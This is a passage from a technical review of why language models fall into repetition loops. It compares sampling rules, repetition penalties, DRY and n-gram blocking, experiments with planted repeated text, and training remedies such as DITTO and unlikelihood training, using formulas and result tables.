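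The newer evidence is compatible with both sides. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B repair software faults as an agent. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on the min-p paper. At temperature 1, the agent fixed 46% of the faults with either nucleus sampling or min-p. At temperature 1.5, it fixed 48% with min-p and none with nucleus sampling, mainly because most software applies temperature before truncation, so nucleus sampling needs far more tokens to reach its probability threshold when the temperature is high. In another test, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the typical number of tokens it kept from 2 to about 90,000. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) makes the related point that samplers must be compared in the same software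 framework, or the framework may cause the differences.

The min-p dispute is more about correct answers and readers' ratings than about loops, and the failures at high temperature are mostly gibberish. At temperature 1, the choice of truncation rule seems to matter little. Roush and colleagues had nine models write long texts and let them stop on their own. They called an output healthy if it had no lasting loop and a model acting as judge found every sampled passage coherent. Between 90% and 93% of outputs were healthy, whichever rule they used.

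### Why truncation helps more with entry than with escape

All three rules keep the most likely token, and dividing by the sum of the kept probabilities, which is below 1, makes that token more likely. So if the next token of a loop ranks first, truncation never makes the loop easier to leave than plain sampling does. If the token with probability 0.60 in the third row of the table continues a loop, plain sampling leaves the loop at that step 40% of the time, nucleus sampling 33%, top-k about 3%, and min-p never.

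As the calculation of loop length showed, nucleus sampling behaves like greedy decoding once the loop token's probability reaches p. The change is abrupt. In a ten-token loop with one rival token at each step and p set to 0.95, the text has a 46% chance of leaving the loop during the next round if each loop token has a probability of 0.94. If each has a probability of 0.95, that chance is zero, and if repetition raises the probabilities further, the sampler cannot end the loop.

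Before a loop forms, the next token of a repeated phrase often has many plausible alternatives. Nucleus sampling keeps these alternatives and sometimes picks one, which greedy decoding never does, so it is much better at preventing loops from starting. It can also break a loop that has only recently formed. Holtzman and colleagues show an example in which only plain and nucleus sampling escaped the repetition. In their experiment, nucleus sampling looped no less often than plain sampling, because random choice prevented the loops while truncation made the text readable.

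Users often combine nucleus sampling with a low temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, so fewer tokens are needed to reach the threshold p. Weidmann and colleagues tested this combination on two newer models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They measured the suffix-extension rate, which is the share of steps that continue an earlier sequence of at least four tokens. Setting the temperature to 0.7 and p to 0.9 raised this rate from 0.106 to 0.136.

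Unlike some truncation rules, locally typical sampling can drop the most probable token. Khanbayov and Kurban found that it did so at 8.8% of steps with a strict setting. With the same setting, however, it keeps only the loop token once that token has a probability of 0.9 and only one other token is possible.

### Penalties on repeated tokens

Truncation doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so breaking a strong loop takes a rule that can lower the rank of the most likely token. *CTRL* (2019), which introduces a language model of the same name, proposed the rule that most software calls the repetition penalty. In its example, a model asked for the capital of Australia ranks Canberra first but gives some probability to Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Greedy decoding produces the right one but leads to repetition in longer texts. The penalty was meant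 to allow decoding almost greedily without the repetition.

With u_i for the logit of token i and t for the temperature, the probability of token i becomes

p(i) = exp(u_i / (t × I_i)) / Σ_j exp(u_j / (t × I_j))

where I_i is the penalty θ if token i has already appeared in the output, and 1 otherwise. *CTRL* recommends a θ of about 1.2 with greedy decoding.

Suppose a loop token has a logit of 4 and the only other candidate, which has not yet appeared in the text, has a logit of 3. Without a penalty, the loop token has a probability of 0.731. A penalty of 1.2 lowers its logit to 3.33 and its probability to 0.583, so greedy decoding still picks it. A penalty of 1.5 lowers its logit to 2.67 and its probability to 0.417, so greedy decoding picks the other token.

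The effect of the repetition penalty also changes if the same constant is added to every logit, even though softmax cancels the constant and the original probabilities stay the same. Dividing a logit of 4 by 1.2 lowers it by about 0.67. If 10 is first added to every logit, that logit becomes 14, and dividing it by 1.2 lowers it by about 2.33.

| Logits of loop token and rival | No penalty | Penalty 1.2 | Penalty 1.5 |
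|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 13 | 0.731 | 0.209 | 0.025 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.731 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.661 |
| −1 and −2 | 0.731 | 0.763 | 0.791 |

The numbers are the loop token's probability at temperature 1. In the last row, the formula in *CTRL* makes repetition more likely, because dividing a negative logit by 1.2 moves it up towards zero. Hugging Face's library avoids this by multiplying negative logits by the penalty. This corrects the direction, but the penalty's effect still depends on the constant added to all the logits. Next-token training only rewards correct probabilities, so it doesn't directly fix that constant, and a penalty of 1.2 may differ in strength between models.

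The repetition penalty treats a token that has appeared once the same as one that has appeared fifty times. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, describes two alternatives that subtract from the logit instead of dividing it:

new u_j = u_j − c_j × α_frequency − (1 if c_j > 0, otherwise 0) × α_presence

where c_j is the number of times the sampler has already picked token j. The presence penalty applies once, and the frequency penalty grows with every use. Adding a constant to all the logits makes no difference to either.

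If the loop token has a logit of 4 and its rival has 3, a presence penalty of 0.5 leaves the loop token ahead at 3.5, however often it has appeared. A frequency penalty of 0.5 produces a tie after two uses and puts the rival ahead after three. A loop token that is a thousand times as likely as its rival leads by 6.9 logits, and the same frequency penalty takes 14 uses to overcome that lead, or more if the loop strengthens. The frequency penalty also counts ordinary words, so in a long text "the" and the comma build up large penalties without any loop. OpenAI suggests coefficients of 0.1 to 1 and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably harm quality.

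Zhu and colleagues report that adding a repetition penalty to greedy decoding with GPT-2 XL raised a diversity score, which falls as phrases repeat, from 20.1 to 99.5 out of 100. The penalty also raised the MAUVE score from 27.0 to 81.3. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes MAUVE as comparing the distribution of generated texts with that of human ones. The score reached 95.4 when the penalty covered only the last 100 tokens and a further adjustment discouraged early stopping. The adjustment was necessary because a strong penalty shortens texts. The penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, so the end-of-text token, which has not appeared, becomes more likely.

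Greedy decoding with a penalty is deterministic but rarely repeats, so determinism alone doesn't cause loops in texts of this length. However, the penalty changes the output substantially. In the windowed version, about 44% of the tokens were not the most probable ones under the model before the penalty.

### Blocking or penalizing repeated sequences

No-repeat n-gram blocking prevents any sequence of n tokens (an n-gram) from occurring twice in a text. This blocks loops, which repeat tokens in the same order, but still allows tokens to be reused in new orders, as they are in ordinary text. If the last n − 1 tokens occurred earlier in the text, the rule sets the probability of whatever token followed them there to zero. With n = 4, if a text already contains "the number of whales", the sampler can't choose "whales" after a second "the number of".

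Blocking all repeats of a set length makes long verbatim loops impossible, but it also prevents legitimate repetition. Weidmann and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.2% on GSM8K, a set of math problems whose solutions often have to state the same quantity twice, and from 79.2% to 71.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The repetition penalty reduced accuracy less, to 88.4% on GSM8K and 76.8% on MMLU. Lazaridis and colleagues also found that a repetition penalty damaged code written by Gemma 4.

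Their alternative is DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself". Weidmann invented the method and wrote its first implementations before co-writing the paper that evaluates it. Like n-gram blocking, DRY looks for earlier places where the text matches its current ending, but it subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the match. For each candidate token v, let n be the length of the longest matching sequence that v followed earlier. If n is at least L, the new logit is

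u_v − λ × β^(n − L)

and otherwise the logit stays the same. The main experiment used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. Suppose the text contains "the number of stranded whales" and now ends in "the number of stranded". Counting each word as a token, the match is four tokens long, so "whales" loses 0.8 × 1.75², or 2.45. If its logit was 4 and a rival's was 3, its probability falls from 0.731 to 0.190.

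| Length of match | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount subtracted from the logit | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.45 | 7.5 | 23 | 70 |

The penalty for a six-token match is enough to overcome odds of a thousand to one. The penalty grows exponentially, so unlike a fixed penalty, it can outpace self-reinforcement.

DRY also has a list of sequence breakers, which normally includes line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. It never penalizes a breaker and stops matching when it reaches one, so that tables and speakers' names can recur. In a test on structured formats, removing the list lowered the suffix-extension rate a little further, from 0.053 to 0.041. But DRY then penalized a token that the format required at 28.4% of steps, up from 1.2%.

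DRY misses some loops because of its breakers. It would not have stopped the DistilGPT2 output that consisted of line breaks, because a line break is a breaker. It would probably also have had little effect on the list of constellations that ended in "Volans", because the changing number and the line break keep the matches short. Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that DRY also does nothing about semantic loops.

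The main experiment covered 16,566 outputs of up to 256 tokens each, sampled at temperature 1 from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts included dialogues designed to provoke loops, ordinary requests, and tasks that call for exact copying.

| Method | Suffix-extension rate (match of at least 4 tokens) | Loop-free length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 100 |
| Placebo | 0.121 | 88 |
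| Presence penalty | 0.112 | 99 |
| Frequency penalty | 0.097 | 135 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.083 | 137 |
| DRY | 0.065 | 107 |
| N-gram blocking | 0.043 | 102 |

DRY cut the rate by 47%. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct it had almost no effect on GSM8K or MMLU accuracy, which gives it a clear advantage over n-gram blocking. The comparison with the repetition penalty is less secure because the measure counts exactly the event that DRY penalizes, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the repetition penalty's figure averages two settings while DRY's comes from a single tuned one. The rate of 0.043 in the last row is also puzzling. The paper lists n = 4 for the blocking rule, which should make that rate impossible, because extending a four-token match repeats a five-token sequence.

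The repetition penalty did considerably better than DRY when measured by loop-free length. This fits how the two rules work. The repetition penalty lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared, so it can divert the text before a phrase repeats. DRY does nothing until a repeat is under way, then applies a larger penalty at each step. DRY seems mostly to keep loops from continuing, while the repetition penalty seems to do more to keep them from starting.

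The placebo penalized randomly chosen tokens as often as DRY intervened, and it made almost no difference. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that DRY works because it matches the earlier sequence. But if the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, nearly all already had negligible probability, so penalizing them would have changed almost nothing. Penalizing the most likely token at random steps would have been a stricter test.

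A human study partly addresses the concern about the measure. Raters compared 600 pairs of outputs from Qwen 2.5-7B without knowing which method had produced them. They judged DRY better than no treatment at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons, tied in 45% and worse in 7%. They saw no clear difference between the two in fluency or formatting. When they compared DRY with a repetition penalty of 1.15, they preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of comparisons and the penalty's in 8%, and several remarked that the penalty broke bulleted lists.

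### What a change of sampler can show about cause

These experiments show that the sampler is a cause of loops. Switching from plain sampling to greedy decoding, with the same GPT-2 Large model and the same prompts, raised the loop rate from 0.22% to 73.66%. Raising the temperature reduces looping in reasoning models.

Plain sampling also estimates how much probability the learned distribution assigns to looping texts. For GPT-2 Large and texts of up to 200 tokens, that is about 0.2%, which is close to the share of human texts that meet the same definition of looping. So the distribution as a whole did not give loops too much probability, and greedy decoding selected for them. That may not hold for longer texts or other models. When Roush and colleagues disabled the end token and made ten models write 16,000 tokens at temperature 1, the judged quality fell from about 5 to 2.5 out of 10 under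 every truncation rule.

Even when changing only the sampler stops a loop, both the sampler and the network contributed to it. Greedy decoding can only loop if the network ranks another copy of the phrase first, and a penalty prevents loops by changing that ranking. The sampler's effect depends on the network and vice versa, so there is no way to attribute a percentage of the looping to each. DRY stops a loop whether the network learned to repeat from repetitive training data or from some other source, so an experiment that never changes the weights can't be used to distinguish these causes.

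Changing only the sampler also doesn't show how much of a loop comes from the text already in the context. Pillutla and colleagues point out that training fits a model's predictions to contexts that people wrote, and that its predictions can be quite different when it is given its own output. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step and also fills the context with tokens picked that way. To separate these two effects, an experimenter has to write the repetition into the context by hand and measure the next token's probability before any sampler acts on it.

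## Experiments that plant repetition in the preceding text

Researchers paste a sentence into the context several times, run the model on the result and record the probability of each token in the next copy. These probabilities reflect only the learned distribution, and researchers can also test sentences that the model would never generate.

Holtzman and colleagues repeated "I don't know." in the preceding text and measured the probability of the token "know" in the next copy. It was higher after "I don't know. I don't" than after "I don't" alone, and it kept rising towards 1 as they added more copies. The same happened with most of the phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. It also happened in recurrent networks without attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on particular earlier tokens), so self-reinforcement doesn't require attention.

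### Three thousand sentences, a hundred copies each

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Under greedy decoding, the model tended to repeat whole sentences, such as "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." In Wikitext-103, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

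Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles outside the training data, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. They repeated each sentence or string 100 times and calculated three measures for every copy. An invented example with the sentence "I love oranges." shows how the measures work.

| | I | love | oranges | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
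| Probability the first time | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Probability after one copy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Top-ranked after one copy | no | yes | yes | yes |

The average token probability rises from 0.10 to 0.55. The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more likely than they were the first time, here 100%. The winner rate is the share that are both more likely than before and top-ranked, here 75%. Greedy decoding would pick each of the three winners given the words before it. But it would start the sentence with a word other than "I" and so would not repeat it, which means a high winner rate doesn't guarantee a loop.

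Xu and colleagues report that a single copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, whichever source the sentence came from. With further copies, all three measures rose almost steadily until they leveled off. They rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. This was true of Wikipedia and book sentences compared with random strings, and the same pattern held within the Wikipedia sentences when the researchers split them into five groups by initial probability.

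The third finding is that sentences with a high initial probability are the most prone to self-reinforcement, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences. Sampling produces less probable sentences and can also diverge from a repeated sentence partway through.

Arithmetic partly explains the third finding, though. If one copy multiplied every token's odds by ten, a token with probability 0.2 would rise to 0.71, while one with probability 0.001 would rise only to 0.01. The effect would seem stronger for probable sentences even though the odds rose by the same factor. This distinction hardly matters for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

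### DITTO, a training remedy

If self-reinforcement keeps loops going, training a model against it should reduce them. Xu and colleagues tested this with a method called DITTO. They took sentences from the training text, repeated each one until it filled the model's input of 1,536 tokens, and trained the model to make every copy less likely than the one before. With p_n for a token's probability in copy n, the loss is

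−log(1 − |p_n − λ × p_(n−1)|)

where λ is 0.5 in the main experiment. If a token had probability 0.4 in the previous copy, the target is 0.2. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 1.20, and a probability of 0 gives 0.22, so the loss also discourages the model from ruling out repetition altogether. A variant that penalized only probabilities above the target drove them almost to zero after a single copy, and its output was less like human text.

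Half of the additional training used DITTO's loss, and the other half used ordinary next-token prediction. The researchers then had the models continue Wikipedia articles by 100 tokens under greedy decoding.

| | Standard training | DITTO | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated four-word sequences | 44.2% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| Repeated sentences | 14.5% | 2.85% | 0.01% |
| MAUVE (similarity to human text, 0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.77 | not applicable |
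| Perplexity on real text | 25.68 | 24.33 | not applicable |

After DITTO training, the probabilities of planted sentences fell rapidly with each copy. Human raters preferred DITTO's output to the standard model's in 84% of comparisons under greedy decoding and 65% under nucleus sampling. The model still repeated far more four-word sequences than people do. When the copies used in training filled only 150 tokens, the probabilities gradually rose again in longer texts.

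Unlikelihood training, an earlier method, lowers the probability of tokens already used. Its strongest version cut repeated sentences to 0.05%, well below DITTO's figure, although its output often had little to do with the prompt. When a sentence was planted repeatedly in the preceding text, the probabilities the model gave it still rose with almost every copy. A model can therefore stop looping while self-reinforcement remains, perhaps because it rarely writes the first copy. DITTO also penalizes the first repeat, so its lower repetition can't be attributed to weaker self-reinforcement alone.

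### Larger models and partial copies

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment on eleven OPT and LLaMA models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Repeating "Answer is A" in LLaMA-7B's prompt raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies of a sentence raised its probability substantially in every model.

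Xu's and Yan's teams both found that strings of random tokens become more likely when the preceding text contains copies of them, but the size of the effect differed. In Xu's model it was weaker than for real sentences, while in Yan's experiments the probability came close to 1. Yan and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of training text may explain the difference. They say Xu's model had 150 million parameters, but Xu and colleagues report 750 million. If the larger figure is right, two of Yan's OPT models were smaller than Xu's and still showed strong reinforcement. That would make the amount of training text the more likely explanation, but nobody varied the two factors separately.

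Yan and colleagues then held a few tokens of a random string fixed and filled the other positions with new random tokens in each repetition, as in "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". Even a single shared token became more likely over 20 repetitions. The probability of two adjacent shared tokens rose from near 0 to about 0.4. When other tokens separated the two, it reached only about 0.2, regardless of the size of the gap. The effect was stronger with more shared tokens and in larger models.

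These partial copies resemble a soft loop, such as the Gemma list that repeated "Volans" under new numbers. Reinforcement evidently does not require exact repetition of the whole line.

The same effect helps models learn from examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. A prompt might contain several solved multiple-choice questions, each ending with "Answer:" and a letter. When Yan and colleagues replaced the text of the questions and options with random tokens, LLaMA-65B still answered with a letter from A to D. The model became much less likely to do so when they changed the option labels and the word "Answer:" from example to example, because it had learned the form of an answer from the repeated format.

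Repeating the same answer across the examples in a prompt can also mislead a model. Given five solved examples whose correct answers were evenly spread among the options, LLaMA-65B correctly answered 60% of the questions whose answer was D and 64% of the others. When the researchers reordered the options so that D was correct in every example, accuracy rose to 77% on the D questions and fell to 58% on the others.

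Self-reinforcement also depends on where the repeated word would come next. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, planted up to 30 copies of a noun and measured its probability in two places. Directly after the copies, the probability rose and leveled off in the three models tested this way. After a new sentence opening, it rose at first but then fell as the copies increased, in all 13 models tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability after a new opening peaked at 0.22 with three copies and fell to 0.065 with thirty. Starting a new kind of sentence may therefore offer a way out of a loop.

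### How a loop becomes nearly permanent

As calculated earlier, a ten-token loop with a constant probability of 0.9 per token lasts only about half an extra round on average. Now suppose the chance of leaving at each token halves every round, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 and so on. Under plain sampling, about 84% of these loops end within three rounds, but a loop that survives them has a 78% chance of never ending.

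Chen and Wang found that probabilities in real models don't keep approaching 1 at that rate. They tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on English and Chinese sentences repeated up to 200 times. The odds in favor of the typical loop token rose steeply over the first few copies, then slowly in most models. After 200 copies, they ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to tens of millions to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

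A loop is easier to leave than the odds for its typical token suggest, because a single position with weaker odds is enough for an exit. After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving during the next repetition under plain sampling was about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B. For Qwen3-8B it was about 1 in 6,000, the lowest of the eleven models, although Gemma-2-9B had the highest odds for its typical token.

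With p set to 0.9, nucleus sampling had closed every exit for half the sentences after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model.

### The same effect in ordinary output

The results from planted copies matter more because models seem to respond similarly to repetition in their own text. Xu and colleagues checked the South Crater loop, which their model had written itself, and found that the probability of "located" rose in much the same way. Pipis and colleagues saw the same in reasoning models, where the next-token probabilities looked fairly normal at the start of a loop and became more and more concentrated as the text repeated.

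Zhu and colleagues measured reinforcement during ordinary decoding with GPT-2 XL. Their reinforcement ratio is the share of all sequences of a given length that recur with a higher average probability than before. The earlier comparison of samplers gave this ratio for four-token sequences, and it is higher for shorter ones.

| Decoding rule | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
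| Greedy | 44.1% | 43.2% | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 23.7% | 10.8% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 17.6% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Greedy with penalties | 5.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Under greedy decoding, the ratio hardly falls as the sequences get longer, as would happen with loops, since they repeat whole phrases. Under nucleus sampling, single tokens often recur with a higher probability, as names and common words do in any text, but longer sequences rarely do. The ratio doesn't measure how much of the rise the earlier copy caused, because a word may also become more likely when it fits the topic. The planted experiments isolate the effect of the earlier copies by varying only their number.

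Speech models show a similar effect. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied two models that listen and talk at the same time in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*. They inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often each model said it over the next 20 seconds. The models said it more often when it had been inserted more times. This test is less direct than measuring probabilities, because the spoken words also depend on the sampler.

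### Whether self-reinforcement is a defect

Once a text has repeated a line fifty times, another copy is often the best prediction. Song refrains, tables and code contain patterns that a good model should continue. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) reports an experiment in which 100 people read passages from spoken stories, repeated up to three times, and guessed the next word at intervals. GPT-2 Small did about as well as people on the first presentation. After that it was almost perfect, while people improved slowly. The model's confidence was justified because the passages did repeat, and people did worse mainly because they could not remember every word.

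Suppressing repetition can make models fail at tasks that require it. Chen and Wang gave two models 12 tasks that asked for exact repetition, such as copying a sentence eight times or putting the same chorus after every verse. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 95% of attempts with its default sampler, but in 10% with DRY, a penalty that grows with the length of a repeated sequence. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 91% to 12%.

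Yan and colleagues argue that models learn reinforcement because it improves their predictions. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. This may be partly because only common words reach high counts. A training experiment gives stronger support. When the researchers hid the words in a passage's opening that would recur later, a small model learned to predict the rest less well than when they hid the same number of random words.

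Xu and colleagues view copying less favorably. They call it a shortcut and point out that people usually avoid repeating a full sentence, since it adds no information. But most of their measurements start from a sentence that has already begun to repeat. After "I love oranges. I love", the word "oranges" is a reasonable guess, even if a good writer would not have started the sentence again. To show that the model is overconfident, they would have to compare its probabilities with how often people finish a sentence once they have begun to repeat it. The first token of each copy would be especially informative, because at that point the model either starts to repeat the sentence or begins a new one.

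DITTO provides some evidence that strong reinforcement of repetition is a flaw. Training a model to reinforce repetition less improved its perplexity on real text from 25.68 to 24.33. Perplexity should have worsened if strong reinforcement were always the best prediction. The extra training may account for some of the gain. The result also comes from one model trained on Wikipedia, where repeated sentences are rare, and might not hold for a model that also writes code and song lyrics.

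Self-reinforcement is hard to call a defect in itself. A high probability of repeating earlier text is correct when a user asks for a chorus. It is harmful when a model has started repeating a sentence by mistake, although even then another repetition is a plausible continuation of the text.

### How the first repetition arises

Because the researcher supplies the first copy in a planted experiment, the design is much better at explaining why loops persist than why they start. Xu and colleagues found that one copy already raises the probability of most of its tokens, which extends the explanation to an earlier stage of the loop. But this finding doesn't explain why a model starts the same sentence again, when most sentences in ordinary text appear only once.

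In one of Kim and colleagues' speech models, the word that came to dominate the loop had become more frequent before the loop began, which suggests that the loop built up gradually from ordinary repetition. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 non-looping outputs from reasoning models and found that, just before a loop, attention shifted sharply towards some tokens where the model had been uncertain what to write. They call this shift a trigger, but their comparison can't rule out that an earlier difficulty in the reasoning caused both the shift and the loop.

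*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition in language models, so some loops that arise on their own may behave differently from planted repetition. The planted copies in these studies are also mostly exact, so the studies provide little evidence about semantic loops.

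## Comparisons of training data, training methods and models

Planting copies of a phrase in a model's context raises the phrase's probability, but such experiments can't explain why a trained network responds this way. To find out, researchers vary the training text, training method or model, keep the decoding rule fixed, and compare how often the resulting models loop.

### Repetition in the training text

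Models may loop because they learn from text in which people repeat themselves. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a text that had already occurred in it. They sorted the training text of five datasets by this measure, cut each dataset into six parts of equal size, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Under greedy decoding, models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and the models' output was over ten times as repetitive as their training text.

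Sorting training text by how repetitive it is also changes its content, since the most repetitive part of Wikipedia probably contains more lists and sports results than the rest. The relation between repetition in the training text and in the model's output also held only within each dataset. Court opinions repeat fewer two-word sequences than Wikipedia articles do (2.8% against 3.6%), yet a model trained on court opinions repeated more of them than one trained on Wikipedia (51.7% against 47.1%).

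A second experiment kept the training text unchanged but limited what the model could learn from repetitions in it. When a word sequence occurred more than once in a training passage, each layer had a 60% chance of being unable to attend to any of its occurrences. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but often without access to the earlier copy. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other models with the same number of randomly chosen words hidden. The table gives the share of two-word sequences that were repeats in text generated with greedy decoding.

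| Training text | Standard training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Court opinions | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

This is good evidence that models learn to loop from ordinary repetition in human writing, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the network. A model that has few chances to copy during training may never develop the internal parts that do the copying, so the result fits both accounts Vera Zúñiga set out.

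The copying that models learn is also useful. Hiding repeated words raised perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 22.0 to 28.3. DITTO, which penalizes only artificial repetition, did not cause this increase. Li and colleagues classified 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia. Almost half were grammatical, about a quarter were stock phrases like "pair of", and about a quarter related to the topic of the passage. When they hid the earlier occurrence from a standard GPT-2 model, the probability of the later one fell noticeably only for topic-related words.

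Li and colleagues argue that several other remedies work because they reduce what a model learns from repetition. For example, the share of repeated two-word sequences was 47.1% without merging and 41.9% when pairs of high-inflow words were merged. Merging only the pairs that repeat within a passage involved about a quarter as many words and gave a share of 43.6%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs gave 52.4%.

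Their results with ScaleGrad, which trains a model to favor words not yet used, support the argument less well. Applying ScaleGrad to all words cut repetition to 12.5%. Applying it to only a fifth of the words cut repetition to 17.5% when those words were repeated ones and to 23.0% when they were random, so applying it to random words still achieved about 70% of the full reduction.

In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot. Further training on instructions and responses reduced repetition in Llama 2 7B only when the added text had little repetition itself. Training on Alpaca, where 5.5% of two-word sequences are repeats, lowered the share of repeated two-word sequences in the model's output from 47.8% to 15.1%. Training on instruction data built from Wikipedia articles,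 where 10.3% are repeats, raised that share to 54.1%. The two datasets also differ in subject and style, which may account for some of the difference in results.

### What a model learns first

Some repetition may be left over from early training. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early on, at about 90% of positions, the model's top-ranked next token was one that had already appeared in the passage. The model gradually learned to predict new tokens.

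Developers usually stop training when a model's predictions on unseen text stop improving. At that point in this run, the model still predicted many more repeated tokens than real text contains. Longer training brought repetition close to the human level, but by then the model had memorized its small training set and its continuations no longer fitted the prompts.

Guan and Huang also changed the training text. They built three datasets of 20,000 examples from Wikipedia, trained a model on each, and counted how many greedy continuations ended in a loop.

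| Training text | Outputs ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Original passages | 60.4% |
| Thirty random sentences per example | 96.0% |
| Thirty random sentences with almost no shared words nearby | 1.7% |

In the third dataset, any five neighboring sentences had at most one token in common, usually the full stop. Removing nearly all nearby repetition from the training text removed nearly all loops, which shows that repetition in the data matters a great deal. But people don't write this way, since even "the" could not appear in two neighboring sentences, so the experiment doesn't offer a practical way to prevent loops.

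The result for the second dataset is harder to interpret because the random sentences differed from the original passages in two ways. They shared more words with the preceding text, which would explain the extra loops, but they also gave the model nothing to learn about how one sentence should follow from another. Guan and Huang think this lack of continuity matters too. In a separate test, they found that context more than about 50 tokens back did not help a model predict new words, whereas context up to about 160 tokens back helped it predict repeated words. A model that learns little about how new content develops over a long passage may be able to continue only by copying.

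Their remedy uses a copy of the model from early in training. Wherever the real next word is new but the early copy predicts a repeated one, they multiply the early copy's logits by 4 and add them to those of the model in training. If the early copy puts a repeated word 2 logits ahead of the correct one, the multiplication raises that lead to 8, so the model in training must put the correct word more than 8 logits ahead for it to rank first in the sum. After training, they discard the early copy and keep the model that learned to offset it. On Wikipedia text under greedy decoding, the share of tokens that had appeared among the previous 16 fell from 41.2% to 23.3%, compared with 17.4% in human text. For the previous 128 tokens, it fell from 83.3% to 62.5%, compared with 46.3% in human text, and the model could still fall into loops.

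### Whether the usual training loss is to blame

Standard training raises the probability of each real next token, given the human text before it. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that this objective is a primary cause of repetition. It optimizes probabilities overall and puts little emphasis on which token ranks first, but greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token. It also never trains the model on its own output.

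The model predicted repeated words too often even when the context was entirely human text. Its top-ranked next token was one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was one of them 49% of the time. Errors that build up during generation can't explain this difference.

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to words already used. The loss at each step is

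−log p(x) − α Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

where x is the correct next token, α sets the strength of the penalty, and c runs over the tokens that have already appeared, leaving out x itself. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.2 and an earlier word has 0.5. The usual loss is 1.61, and with α = 1 the penalty adds 0.69. Lowering the earlier word's probability to 0.1 would cut the penalty to 0.11.

A second version of the method penalizes repetition in the model's own output. The model generates 100 tokens by greedy decoding, and the penalty applies to each token that belongs to a repeated sequence. This training took only 1,500 updates.

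| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Repeated four-word sequences, beam search | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Penalty on words already used | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Penalty on repeats in own output | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | not applicable |

When both models used beam search, crowdworkers found the output of the model with both penalties more natural than the standard model's in 82% of comparisons. They showed no clear preference between the new model's beam search output and text produced by the standard model with nucleus sampling, although a small group of language researchers preferred the new model's output in 83% of comparisons.

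The standard model and the one in the third row predict real text about equally well, yet one repeats three times as much as the other. The usual loss therefore does little to determine how a model behaves under greedy decoding. This does not show that the loss causes loops, since a penalty on repetition would reduce loops whatever their cause. Li and colleagues also point out that their models with repeated words hidden used the standard loss and still repeated little. The planted copies showed that self-reinforcement survives unlikelihood training, so the method seems to work mostly by keeping loops from starting.

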